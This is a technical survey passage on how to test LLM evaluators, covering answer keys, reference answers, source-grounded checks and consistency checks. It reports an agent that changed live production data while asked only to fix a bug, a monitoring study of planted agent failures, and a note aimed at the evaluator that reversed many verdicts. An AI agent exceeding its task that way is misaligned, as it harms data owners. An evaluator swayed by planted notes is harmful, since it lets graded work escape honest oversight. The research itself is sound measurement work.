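*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the constructed language Lojban. For each solution, experts either confirmed that it was correct or described its flaws. Evaluators had to classify each solution, or each sentence in some datasets, as correct or flawed, and then name any error. The table compares the best model with human experts. F1 combines the share of correct items that a grader accepts with the share of accepted items that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

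| Dataset | Classifying, best model (F1) | Classifying, experts (F1) | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about code | 0.970 | 0.890 | 77% | 60% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The experts' low scores on medical exam questions come from a single clinician. Recchia and colleagues note that several working together might have done better.

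An evaluator can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and a test that only counts correct rejections would miss this. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o classified solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the errors. Evaluators struggled most with arguments that used faulty reasoning to reach the right conclusion about a program, because a correct conclusion doesn't reveal the flaw. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and experts did so in 26%.

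Testers often ask a language model to write the flawed versions, and mistakes in this step can go unnoticed. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English test in which a wrong setting cut one model's false answers to a few words. One evaluator then appeared to be 32 percentage points less accurate in one language than in the other. The gap persisted when the researchers went from 50 items to 500, and they found a mechanism that seemed to explain it. The gap disappeared when they corrected the setting. No statistical check had caught the fault, and they found it only by reading the answers. The paper recommends making flawed answers by altering correct ones according to a fixed rule, so that a program can confirm each alteration is what the tester intended.

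### Ranking failures and scoring their severity

Some evaluators have to detect failures and judge how bad they are. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions into records of real AI coding sessions. Sixteen models then scored 2,904 sessions for severity from 1 to 10.

The study used two measures because an evaluator can put failures in the right order and still get their severity wrong. Suppose five sessions have true severities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and an evaluator scores them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order, is a perfect 1, but the scores are too low by an average of 2.4 points. A developer who reviews the two highest-scoring sessions would still see the two most severe failures, but an alert that triggers at scores of 7 or more would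 miss both.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. Sonnet 5, with its thinking mode off, reached 0.89 but was still off by about one point on average. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference severity was 8, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, calling the harm trivial. GPT-5.5 graded more harshly and came closer to the reference here, but harsher scores weren't always more accurate. When an agent saved a harmless public token, with a reference severity of 2, Opus 4.8 gave it 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7.

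A tester who plants a failure knows that it is there, but not how severe it is. Apollo Research got its reference severities from a pipeline of several language models that were told what had been inserted. The researchers agreed with the pipeline in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand, but the severity results still partly measure the evaluators' agreement with other models. The task was also easier than real monitoring, because each evaluator was told which kind of failure to look for.

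### Reference answers written by experts

A tester can hide an expert's answer from the evaluator and use it to check the evaluator's verdicts, or include it in the grading prompt. An evaluator's accuracy with the answer in the prompt is weak evidence of its accuracy without it.

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Experts judged which answers were correct, and five of the models then served as evaluators. Because these five had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each evaluator could answer from those it couldn't. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when it had to pick the correct answer from a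 pair.

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o agreed closely with experts only on questions it could answer itself. Writing out its own answer first helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Giving it the expert's answer nearly closed the gap in agreement between questions it could answer and those it couldn't.

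A reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the evaluators' average kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found errors or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark.

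Part of the improvement from expert references may come from the study's design, since the human experts saw the same references when they graded. If a reference contained a mistake, the evaluator and the experts could both have followed it.

A test with computed answers avoids that problem. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) calculated the answers to 755 questions about solar cells from a database of 45,441 device records. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded 4,530 answers from six systems. It graded 99.4% of them correctly when the prompt included the computed answer, but only 84.9% when it didn't. The lower figure is only about five points better than marking every answer wrong, since 79.6% of the answers were wrong.

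The average also hides large differences between systems. Without the computed answers, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the most accurate of the six systems, which queried the database directly. It therefore estimated that system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Opus accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers when it saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it saw the computed answers. Smaller evaluators did worse. Without the computed answers, Qwen3-14B gave first place to a system that had no access to any documents and was right only 4.2% of the time.

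An evaluator can even report the right average while misjudging many items. When Opus saw the passages that the systems had retrieved but not the computed answers, it estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, compared with a true figure of 20.4%. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, but wrong answers were so much more common that the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

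Evaluators in other settings also tend to be too lenient without a reference answer. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested evaluators in three languages and found that they gave credit to incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme case. On a sample that people had also graded, the changes mostly brought the evaluators closer to the human grades.

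Reference answers can hurt evaluation when many answers would be acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had evaluators look for errors in news summaries. Giving them the original article made their error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A good summary can leave out facts that the reference includes, and an evaluator may mistake the omission for an error. References helped on questions with a single right answer.

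Subramanian found a similar split with small, cheap evaluators that return a probability without writing anything out. When given a reference answer from GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as the frontier models. On RewardBench 2, where evaluators pick the best of four replies, the same kind of reference lowered the strongest evaluator's score from 87.0% to 81.8%.

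### Outcomes that arrive later

Sometimes the correct verdict becomes known only after the evaluator has given its own, such as when it judges which of two forecasts is better or which of two experiments will succeed. If the outcome comes after the evaluator's training data ends, that data can't contain the answer.

The main drawback, apart from the wait, is that single outcomes are noisy. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event's true probability is 70%, and one forecast says 70% while another says 90%. The accurate forecast has the better expected score, 0.21 against 0.25. But the overconfident forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so a tester who judged by one outcome would pick the wrong forecast 70% of the time. It would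 take about 84 independent events of this kind for the expected difference in average score to reach twice its standard error.

Published research results can be used to test whether models predict better than experts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) paired abstracts of published studies with versions in which the results had been changed. Human experts identified the original abstract 63% of the time, while language models averaged 81%. Each model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. Still, a published result can turn out to be false, and choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting a result from the plan of an experiment.

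### Whether accuracy carries over to work nobody can check

Known-answer tests are useful for choosing an evaluator only if accuracy on checkable items carries over to the items a developer needs graded. It might carry over, for one reason, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. If grading is usually easier in this way, an evaluator could reliably grade work far harder than anything it could do itself.

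JudgeBench gives only partial support to the idea that judging answers is easier than producing them. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions themselves and compared the results with their scores as evaluators. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of questions correctly and judged 56.6% of pairs correctly. The other three models' two scores were also fairly close, even though an evaluator can guess between two answers. In mathematics, judging was easier for all four models, and GPT-4o scored 75.0% at judging and 58.9% at solving. In coding, judging was harder, and GPT-4o scored 59.5% at judging and 73.8% at solving. One likely reason is that a program is wrong if it fails on a single input, and the evaluator has to find that input by reading the code.

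There is better evidence that skill carries over from easy items to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024) trained models to score solutions to easier competition problems, then used them to choose among solutions to harder ones. The scorers improved results without having seen labels for the hard problems. Skill also seems to carry over between kinds of task. Models' scores on two leaderboards with no grading tasks correlated at 0.95 and 0.96 with the accuracy of Subramanian's small evaluators. These correlations were based on 9 and 12 models, and fell to 0.78 and 0.89 without one family of weak models. All of this evidence comes from items with known answers, so it shows transfer only to harder items that can still be checked.

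The findings in *No Free Labels* suggest where transfer is likely to break down. Let $s$ be the share of items that an evaluator could solve itself, and let $A_{\text{yes}}$ and $A_{\text{no}}$ be its accuracy on the items it could and couldn't solve. Then

$$A = s\,A_{\text{yes}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{no}}$$

Consider two hypothetical evaluators that can each solve 90% of the test items but only 40% of the items that nobody can check.

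| Evaluator | $A_{\text{yes}}$ | $A_{\text{no}}$ | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy on uncheckable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 74.0% |
| Y | 92% | 75% | 90.3% | 81.8% |

A developer who relied on the test would choose X, although Y is much better on the work that matters.

Test items can also differ from real work in ways unrelated to difficulty. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in their test items may not resemble the errors of a model that is trying to deceive. In Apollo Research's data, only 45 sessions had the highest severity, because catastrophes are hard to insert convincingly. Real work may also contain text aimed at the evaluator. When Subramanian included a note addressed to the evaluator in the incorrect answer, it reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49% of Mercury-Decide's. That difference could not have been predicted from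 their JudgeBench scores, which were 83.7% and 79.7% respectively.

Test items can also leak into training data, so an evaluator may have learned the labels. Tan and colleagues suspect this happened with an older benchmark, where the best models scored 97% on mathematics and code items that closely resembled widely used training data. Wrong labels can help detect this, because an evaluator that doesn't rely on memorised labels should disagree with them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They couldn't tell whether it had trained on the test items or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. An evaluator might also recognise that it is being tested and grade more carefully than usual.

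A tester can reduce the problem of difficulty by having each evaluator answer the questions before grading them, then separately reporting its grading accuracy $A_{\text{no}}$ on the questions it got wrong. $A_{\text{no}}$ is a better guide than the overall score for work beyond the evaluator's ability, but it is harder to measure for strong evaluators because they get few questions wrong. An evaluator that solved 95% of JudgeBench would leave only about 18 pairs for estimating $A_{\text{no}}$.

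## Closed-domain tests: checking a verdict against a supplied text

Evaluators often fail known-answer tests because they don't know the answer. A closed-domain consistency test avoids this problem by giving the evaluator a source text and asking whether a statement agrees with it. Neither the evaluator nor the person checking its verdict should need outside knowledge.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A passage says that Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, launched on July 16, 1969 and landed on the Moon four days later. A summary says that both men were 39 and landed on July 16. Someone who had never heard of Apollo 11 could find both errors by comparing the summary with the passage.

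Open-domain grading has no supplied text to check against. The evaluator needs knowledge of history to judge whether the summary is historically accurate, and taste to judge whether it is engaging. The two kinds of grading can also require different verdicts on the same detail. It is true that Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit, but a closed-domain evaluator should reject that detail if the passage leaves him out. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that this rule is harder on people than on models, because human writers more often add outside facts on purpose to give context, while models more often make them up. A closed-domain test also doesn't measure usefulness, since a summary that copied the whole source would pass.

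### Checking claim by claim

A common way to run the check has three steps:

1. Split the output into claims that each state one fact.
2. Compare each claim with the source and mark it as supported or unsupported.
3. Combine the verdicts, either by reporting the share of claims that are supported or by passing the output only if every claim is.

The Apollo summary might yield six claims: Armstrong took part, Aldrin took part, Armstrong was 39, Aldrin was 39, they landed on the Moon, and they landed on July 16. The supplied text supports four of the six, so the summary scores 67% under the first rule and fails under the second.

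Both rules have drawbacks. A long medical summary with one wrong dose among twenty claims scores 95%, which hides the error that matters. The all-or-nothing rule catches it but magnifies the evaluator's own mistakes. If the evaluator wrongly rejects a share $e$ of supported claims, independently of one another, a fully supported output with $m$ claims passes with probability

$$(1-e)^m$$

For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing any model's verdicts. Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed from the annotator's labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B's differed on up to 29%. At an error rate of $e = 0.1$ per sentence, a faithful summary of five sentences would pass only 59% of the time.

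Splitting a summary into claims can also obscure which details are wrong. In another example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the police in the source text investigate Philips and let it keep operating, but the summary says they ordered Amazon to stop. The claim "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" contains two errors but gets a single "unsupported" verdict, and the company mix-up recurs in every other claim that names Amazon.

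Whether splitting a summary into claims improves accuracy seems to depend on the model. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had four models list the errors in summaries and scored the models by F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. The models averaged 0.60 when they reasoned freely and 0.55 when they worked claim by claim. Most of that gap came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dropped from 0.57 to 0.42. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did about equally well both ways.

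Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared the two approaches using balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of supported items accepted} + \text{share of unsupported items rejected}\big)$$

An evaluator that gives every item the same verdict scores 50%, however unbalanced the dataset is. Across four datasets, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% on separate claims and 77.4% on whole summaries with the better of two prompts. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on claims (67.8%) than on whole summaries (58.6%). The prompts also differed, so splitting summaries into claims may not explain all of these differences. *GauntletScore* (2026) breaks each claim into parts and has more than one independent reader check each part. It matches the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard.

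### Comparing a text with itself

Closed-domain tests usually need labels, but a tester can avoid them by choosing items whose correct verdict is certain. For example, every statement in a text is consistent with that text, unless the text contradicts itself. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) used this to check its evaluator, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model extracted a list of facts from a summary and then judged each fact against that same summary. A perfect system would accept them all and score 1.

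GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0.87 and 0.94, depending on who or what had written the summaries. In a second version, it wrote yes/no questions and an answer key about a summary, then answered the questions from the summary. It matched its own key only 83% to 87% of the time, although some of the mismatches were badly formatted keys or missing answers.

Gilhuly and Shahzad treated the evaluator's shortfall from 1 on the self-comparison as a rough margin of error. When they compared facts from the summaries with the original BBC articles, seven summarisation systems had average consistency scores between 0.854 and 0.899. That spread is smaller than the margin, so they concluded it was too small to rank the systems reliably. The BBC's own human-written summaries scored 0.686, low enough to count as a real difference.

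They also suggested using the self-comparison score to choose between evaluators, and extending the test by comparing the source with itself. They ran only one evaluator, so they didn't show that the score picks the better one. There is good reason to doubt that it would without changes. Suppose a share $r$ of the extracted facts really match the text, and the evaluator accepts matching facts with probability $t$ and non-matching ones with probability $u$. The score is then

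$$S = rt + (1-r)u$$

An evaluator that accepts everything has $t = u = 1$ and gets a perfect score. If 5% of the extracted facts are wrong, an evaluator that judges every fact correctly gets only 0.95.

A tester could fix both problems fairly easily. Using sentences copied word for word from the source would remove extraction errors. Adding copies with a changed name or number would create items that the evaluator should reject, and the tester could report the acceptance rates for exact and altered copies separately. However, matching identical sentences is easy, so this test would mostly expose weak evaluators. Faithful paraphrases would be harder to judge, but someone would have to confirm that they are faithful. When Kumar and colleagues had a model restate source texts before judging claims about them, the restatements had a median fidelity of 0.90 on an automatic check, which is high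 but does not guarantee that every restatement was faithful.

### What evaluators miss

Human-labelled benchmarks are harder, though human labellers miss errors too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started with summaries already labelled by people as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. They prompted a language model to suggest as many errors as it could, then checked the suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 contained errors, and the researchers dropped another 88 because they couldn't decide whether those did. The resulting benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 summaries, and its labels may still omit errors that neither the model nor the people noticed.

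Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models on FINAL, with an F1 of 0.67. It found about two-thirds of the errors, and about two-thirds of the errors it reported were real. These models are from 2024, so current ones would probably do better, but the kinds of mistakes the older models made are informative.

The mistake that all four models most often shared was accepting details that were true but missing from the source. For example, a source says a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly adds that the asteroid was Ryugu. The researchers took details like this that GPT-4o had failed to flag and replaced them with false ones, and GPT-4o then caught 88.1%. It might have caught some of the originals on a second attempt, but probably not nearly that many. This suggests that an evaluator's knowledge of the world can make it worse at closed-domain checking.

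The models also flagged facts that the summary had left out, even though they were instructed to check only what it contained. They did better when asked to list errors than when asked for a yes-or-no verdict, because they missed more errors when giving a verdict directly. For the lists, the researchers counted a summary as inconsistent if the model listed at least one error.

Showing an evaluator how people have marked similar work can help a lot. Tamber and colleagues tested this on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each of 75 articles, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. For each summary being judged, their method, FaithJudge, gives the evaluator the other nine summaries of the same article and the errors people found in them. With these examples, o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without them, but Llama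 3.1 8B did not improve.

The 84.0% figure excludes summaries that annotators found questionable and 84 whose additions were true but absent from the article. FaithJudge flagged 34 of those 84, which is correct if the tester wants a strict closed-domain verdict and a mistake otherwise. The method needs people to annotate several summaries of every article, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than new articles. Any annotation errors also go into the prompt, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some in FaithBench.

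Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, show that a lopsided dataset can make a useless checker look good. They compared several automatic measures of hallucination with human labels. On two dialogue datasets, two measures labelled every response a hallucination. Because most responses were hallucinations, those measures largely agreed with much better ones. Their balanced accuracy would have been 50%. GPT-4 was the most dependable measure overall, averaging a weighted F1 score of 0.74, where random guessing gets 0.50 to 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue beat it on one dialogue dataset, scoring 0.83, but got only 0.49 on another.

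### What the evaluator needs to see

Kumar and colleagues measured how much an evaluator's performance depends on seeing the source. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, first without the source documents and then with them. Balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Access to the source mattered far more than the choice of model, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

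Running the evaluator without the source also checks the test itself. If the evaluator still scores well, it must be getting the answers from its own knowledge or from clues in the wording, so the test isn't closed-domain.

The evaluator doesn't need the whole source for every claim. On answers to questions about retrieved passages, Gemini kept 98% of its recall (the share of marked errors it found) when it saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms to 2.88, with almost no loss of recall. In another run, giving the evaluator an unrelated text of similar length instead of no source raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

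On long-document summaries, giving the evaluator the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, apparently because it couldn't use so much text. A developer who needs to check long reports should therefore not rely on a test with short sources.

Newer models don't fully agree with human labels either. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, compared evaluators' verdicts on factual consistency with human labels. Qwen3.6-Plus had a Cohen's kappa of 0.880, while the other four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, fell between 0.768 and 0.791. *DocScope* describes the task as largely saturated for frontier models, meaning that they have little room left to improve, but that is hard to reconcile with Qwen3.6-Plus's large lead. The labels may instead be limiting the scores, since the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.61 on Krippendorff's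 alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Qwen3.6-Plus may be more accurate than the others, or its verdicts may just match the annotators' habits more closely.

The leaderboard scores that *GauntletScore* cites for AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, are also well short of perfect. The best is 76.45 out of 100 and the next best is 70.1.

### Settling disputes by pointing to a passage

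Closed-domain tests are useful for choosing an evaluator mainly because people can settle disputes even if the evaluator is better than they are at finding the evidence. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the retrieved passages didn't give enough information. An evaluator given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply and quoted a range of $100 to $300 per square foot from the first one, which a person can confirm in seconds.

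A person can compare two evaluators quickly by checking only the claims on which they disagree against the supplied text. If two evaluators disagree on 40 of 1,000 claims and the first is right on 30 of them, it is two percentage points more accurate. For each disputed claim, the person can ask the evaluator that accepted it to quote the supporting passage.

Confirming that a claim has no support is harder than confirming that it has some. If the quoted passage doesn't support the claim, another one might, and a person may have to read the whole source to rule that out. People also disagree about how much inference to allow between a source and a claim. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which combines six datasets, warns that their labels may not match because each dataset defines errors differently.

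### When scores bunch together

Strong evaluators will make too few mistakes on easy items to be told apart. An evaluator that is right on 98% of 200 items has made only four mistakes, and its score has a standard error of about one percentage point. To make the expected gap between a 98% evaluator and a 99% evaluator twice its standard error, a tester would need about 1,200 items if their errors are independent, or about 400 if the better evaluator is wrong only on items that the other also gets wrong.

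Harder items help only if their labels are right, and factual-consistency datasets contain many wrong labels. In the original labels behind FINAL, people had wrongly labelled 128 summaries consistent. A perfect evaluator would reject those summaries, so it would match at most 74.4% of the "consistent" labels. Even if it matched every "inconsistent" label, its balanced accuracy would be at most 87.2%. When evaluators all score around 80% or 85% on data like this, the cause may be wrong labels rather than a limit on how good evaluators can get.

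The choice of dataset can also change which evaluator scores highest. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for four models that Tamber and colleagues ran with the same prompt on whole summaries.

| Evaluator | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
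| o3-mini-high | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

Three models each come first on at least one dataset. The model o3-mini-high leads on two but is almost eight points behind the top model on TofuEval. GPT-4o's FaithBench score may be unfairly low, because GPT-4o was one of the detectors whose disagreements decided which articles the dataset included.

### Whether the ranking carries over to open-domain grading

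There is very little evidence on whether the best closed-domain evaluator is also the best at open-domain grading. Rankings change even between closed-domain datasets, so they probably don't carry over reliably to open-domain grading.

Two studies compare a single evaluator's performance on both kinds of criteria. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the same answers from 0 to 2. On whether the answers stuck to the retrieved text, their average scores differed by 0.035 and kappa was 0.40. On whether the answers were correct, GPT-5.4's average was 0.202 higher and kappa was 0.14. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public health questions, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with reviewers on faithfulness about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.7. On a separate criterion,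 factual consistency, its agreement with them was close to zero. Good closed-domain grading therefore doesn't guarantee good grading in general, but comparing how evaluators rank on the two kinds of criteria would require testing several of them.

There are also reasons to expect the rankings to differ. Supplying the evidence hides differences in what evaluators know, just as most of Subramanian's small evaluators scored nearly the same on JudgeBench when given reference answers. Knowledge that helps an evaluator check a fact without a source can also mislead it in a closed-domain test. For example, an evaluator that knows the asteroid is Ryugu is more likely to wrongly accept the name when checking it against a supplied text.

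Similarly, a stronger model isn't necessarily better at sticking to a source when it writes summaries instead of grading them. *GauntletScore* reports that Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 12.1% on a summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A developer can rely less on this kind of transfer by turning part of the open-domain task into a closed-domain one. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends replacing the question "is this good?" with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Experts write the list, and the evaluator checks each answer against it. The post describes this as an effective safeguard as long as a model doesn't write the list, so it only works on questions where people still know what a good answer needs to say.

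## Consistency tests: checking an evaluator's verdicts against one another

A developer who has neither an answer key nor a source text can still find some of an evaluator's mistakes with a consistency test. The developer asks the evaluator related questions and checks whether its verdicts contradict one another. If the evaluator prefers reply A to reply B, then prefers B when their order is swapped, the developer knows that one of the verdicts is wrong, even without knowing which reply is better.

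*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using consistency checks to test systems that outperform people. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. Anyone can spot a violation without knowing how good Argentina is.

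In general, the tester finds inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with some relation $P$ between them, which guarantees a relation $Q$ between the correct answers:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q\big(y^*(x_1), \dots, y^*(x_n)\big)$$

If the evaluator's verdicts $J(x_1), \dots, J(x_n)$ break $Q$, at least one of them is wrong. The violation doesn't show which one.

### Repeating the same prompt

The simplest consistency test runs one prompt several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness they use. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two replies to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. The flip rate for a question is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

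$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the verdicts of each kind, and $N$ is the number of runs. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median flip rate was 4% for one evaluator and 6% for the other, while 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%. Yagubyan chose replies of similar quality, so flips would probably be rarer on pairs with an obvious winner. The order of the replies also varied between runs, so position bias may account for some of the flips.

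Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each. On SummaC, which asks whether a summary is consistent with its source, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. All three were less consistent on MT-Bench, where evaluators choose between two chatbot conversations. Even the most consistent model there, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

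Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from how the provider's servers batch requests and round numbers.

Making an evaluator more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared each model's balanced accuracy on SummaC under three conditions.

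| Evaluator | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Randomness switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier found no benefit from switching off randomness. They conclude that it hurts performance, but the drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking a majority vote did help all three models.

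Taking a majority vote over repeated runs improves verdicts only on items that the evaluator usually gets right. With 11 independent runs, the majority is right 75% of the time on an item that the evaluator gets right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time on an item that it gets right 40% of the time. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability. This is the number of runs needed to find the evaluator's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

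Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable of the 21 models they tested, had the lowest accuracy on JudgeBench, at 64.5%.

### Swapping the options

Swapping the order of the two replies exposes position bias, which repeating the comparison in the same order misses. Norman and colleagues ran 16 evaluators on pairs in both orders. The median evaluator changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. One possible reason is that two MT-Bench replies can be about equally good, so even a strong evaluator has no firm basis for choosing.

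The share of contradictions limits how accurate an evaluator can be. Suppose one reply in each pair really is better, the evaluator has to choose one, and it contradicts itself on a share $c$ of the pairs. On each of those pairs exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so its accuracy there is 50%. On every other pair, its two verdicts are either both right or both wrong. Its overall accuracy $A$ therefore satisfies

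$$\frac{c}{2} \le A \le 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

With $c = 0.2$, accuracy is between 10% and 90%, so a developer who needs more than 90% can reject this evaluator without any labels. But a perfectly consistent evaluator has $c = 0$, and its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. If one evaluator contradicts itself on 5% of pairs and another on 30%, their accuracies could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5% and from 15% to 85%, respectively, so the more consistent one could still be much less accurate.

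An extra assumption gives a more precise estimate. If the evaluator is equally accurate in both orders and its errors in one order are independent of its errors in the other, then $c = 2A(1-A)$. For an evaluator that does better than chance, this gives

$$A = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 2c}}{2}$$

JudgeBench has known correct answers, so it can show how well this works. The table applies both formulas to the three evaluators whose flip rates rose most between MT-Bench and JudgeBench in the study by Norman and colleagues. The measured accuracy comes from a separate run.

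| Evaluator | Verdicts that changed with the order | Highest possible accuracy | Estimate assuming independent errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 81% | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 87% | 85% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 89% | 87% | 80% |

The estimate is too high for all three, and by 19 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The errors aren't independent, because an evaluator that misjudges a pair in one order often misjudges it in the other. Llama 3.3 70B also contradicted itself much less than GPT-4o-mini but was slightly less accurate, so choosing the evaluator with fewer contradictions would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

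### Changing the wording or the scale

A verdict should also stay the same when the tester rewords the grading instructions without changing their meaning. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent prompts and gave both to each of the two evaluators on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 runs, so some changes on close questions may be due to chance.

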